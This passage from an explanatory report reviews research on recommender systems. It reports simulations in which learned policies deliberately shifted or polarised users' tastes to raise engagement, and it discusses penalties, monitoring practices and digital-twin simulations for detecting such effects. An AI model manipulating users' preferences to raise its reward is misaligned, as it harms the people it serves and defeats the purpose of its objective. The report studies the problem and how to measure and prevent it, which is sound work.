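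Their simulation had five kinds of user, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and 30 recommendations per session. They programmed the users to become more attached to their own side after seeing posts from the other, up to a click rate of 75 percent. With left-wing users, the learned policy first showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts to identify their political leaning. It then showed mainly right-wing posts, which got few clicks but strengthened the users' preference for left-wing posts, and later exploited that preference. The policy tampered with every kind of user except the centrist.

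Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes drift towards those that the available content satisfies. Some tastes made users' choices more predictable and so allowed more engagement. The table gives separate scores for the items users chose, based on their tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

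| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by leading users to items they would not originally have valued. The one-step recommender also changed users' tastes, but less. The penalised versions included all three standards in their training reward. For the long-term recommender, this reduced engagement somewhat but kept users much closer to their original tastes.

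A real platform cannot observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from logged choices and predict how they would change. This model correctly ranked the penalised long-term policy above the unpenalised one. But it overestimated the harmful, unpenalised policy, giving it a total score of 8.91 across the three standards when the true total was 6.33.

The penalty also discourages changes that people might welcome, such as acquiring a taste for opera. Random recommendations only roughly approximate how tastes would develop without a recommender.

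### What real platforms show

The evidence that recommenders learn to change users' preferences to increase reward comes only from simulations. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the incentive would have an effect, and Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed their simulated users to polarise in response to recommendations. Both simulations show that ordinary learning algorithms can find a strategy that changes preferences if one exists. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of undesirable influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

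Field evidence supports weaker claims. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of the film site MovieLens, which found that the films recommended to users and the films they chose became less varied over time. They also cite three studies of online news that found evidence against echo chambers, and a 2015 Facebook study in which users' own choices contributed more than the algorithm did. Another study found that online services were associated with greater polarisation but also more exposure to opposing views. These studies date from 2018 or earlier, and an association between recommendations and narrower viewing does not show which caused the other.

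The bedtime campaign described earlier is more direct evidence of a feedback loop, because the recommender learned from viewers' responses to show some of them more celebrity content. If these viewers already liked celebrities, as the researchers believe, the loop updated the system's estimates of their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. The six-month experiment by Stray and co-authors found that changing a ranking can slightly alter users' attitudes, but none of the ranking algorithms it tested had learned to alter attitudes as a way to increase engagement.

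### Why a short test can miss the change

Suppose a new policy gradually bores people and each week lowers the share who return by another 0.05 percentage points. After two weeks the difference is 0.1 points, and after a year it is 2.6. A test whose smallest detectable difference is 0.3 points would have to run for six weeks to detect the decline.

A longer test would still miss effects on the whole market. If a policy doubles the number of comedy clips shown to 1 percent of users, the total audience for comedy grows by only about 1 percent, so creators have little reason to make more. After a full release, the audience doubles, and creators may make more comedy. Even if they did so during the test, both groups would see the same new clips, so comparing the groups would not reveal the effect.

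Platforms can use other test designs for some of these problems. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including randomising creators as well as viewers, and assigning whole groups of connected users to the same policy. Another, the switchback test, alternates policies over time. It can capture effects on everyone using the platform that day, but a slow change in taste carries over into the periods when the old policy is running.

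After release, each kind of monitoring detects different problems.

| Practice | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing to a small share of users first | Faults and large, immediate losses | Slow effects and creators' responses |
| Continuing to randomise some recommendations | Changes in how people respond to items, including rarely shown ones | Whether the policy caused those changes |
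| Keeping some users on the old policy for months | Slow effects on individual users | Effects that reach both groups, such as a changed catalogue |
| Comparing predictions with new records before retraining | Outside changes in users and items | Errors that the model and its own data share |
| Simulating the platform | Possible long-term and market-wide effects | Anything the simulation leaves out or gets wrong |

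Retraining keeps a model up to date, but each round also trains it on behaviour that its own recommendations influenced, as in Chaney and colleagues' simulation. Continued randomisation limits this by still showing users less popular items. A group kept on the old policy also needs a model that does not learn from everyone else's clicks. Otherwise the comparison can be distorted in the same way as the earlier A/B test, in which two models shared one log.

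### A platform made of software

A digital twin is a simulation detailed enough to stand in for a real system. Zhang and colleagues built one with separate parts for users, videos, individual viewings and the platform's rules, so a researcher can change one rule without changing anything else. The simulated users' memories fade, and their preferences shift with what they watch. A language model can write users' background profiles, video captions and creators' plans, while simpler rules handle most viewing decisions to keep costs down.

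In one experiment, simulated creators planned their next three days of videos using either a fixed template or GPT-4. The share of creators with access to GPT-4 was 0, 20, 50 or 100 percent. Average watch time was about 9.7 seconds either way. Income from viewers' gifts was 3.6 percent higher with GPT-4 planning and slightly more evenly spread among creators.

The 199-unit difference in income is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 353 with the template and 484 with GPT-4. The averages for GPT-4 planning also appear to include the runs in which no creator used it, which would understate any effect. Zhang and colleagues infer from the stable watch figures that the platform's recommendation and promotion rules affect viewing more than creators' plans do. However, the simulation's designers decided how strongly each of those affects what people watch.

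A simulation like this can explore a market-wide change without exposing anyone to it, but realistic captions and personas do not make its predictions accurate. A platform could test the predictions by simulating a past policy change of its own, using only data from before the change, and comparing the result with what users and creators did.
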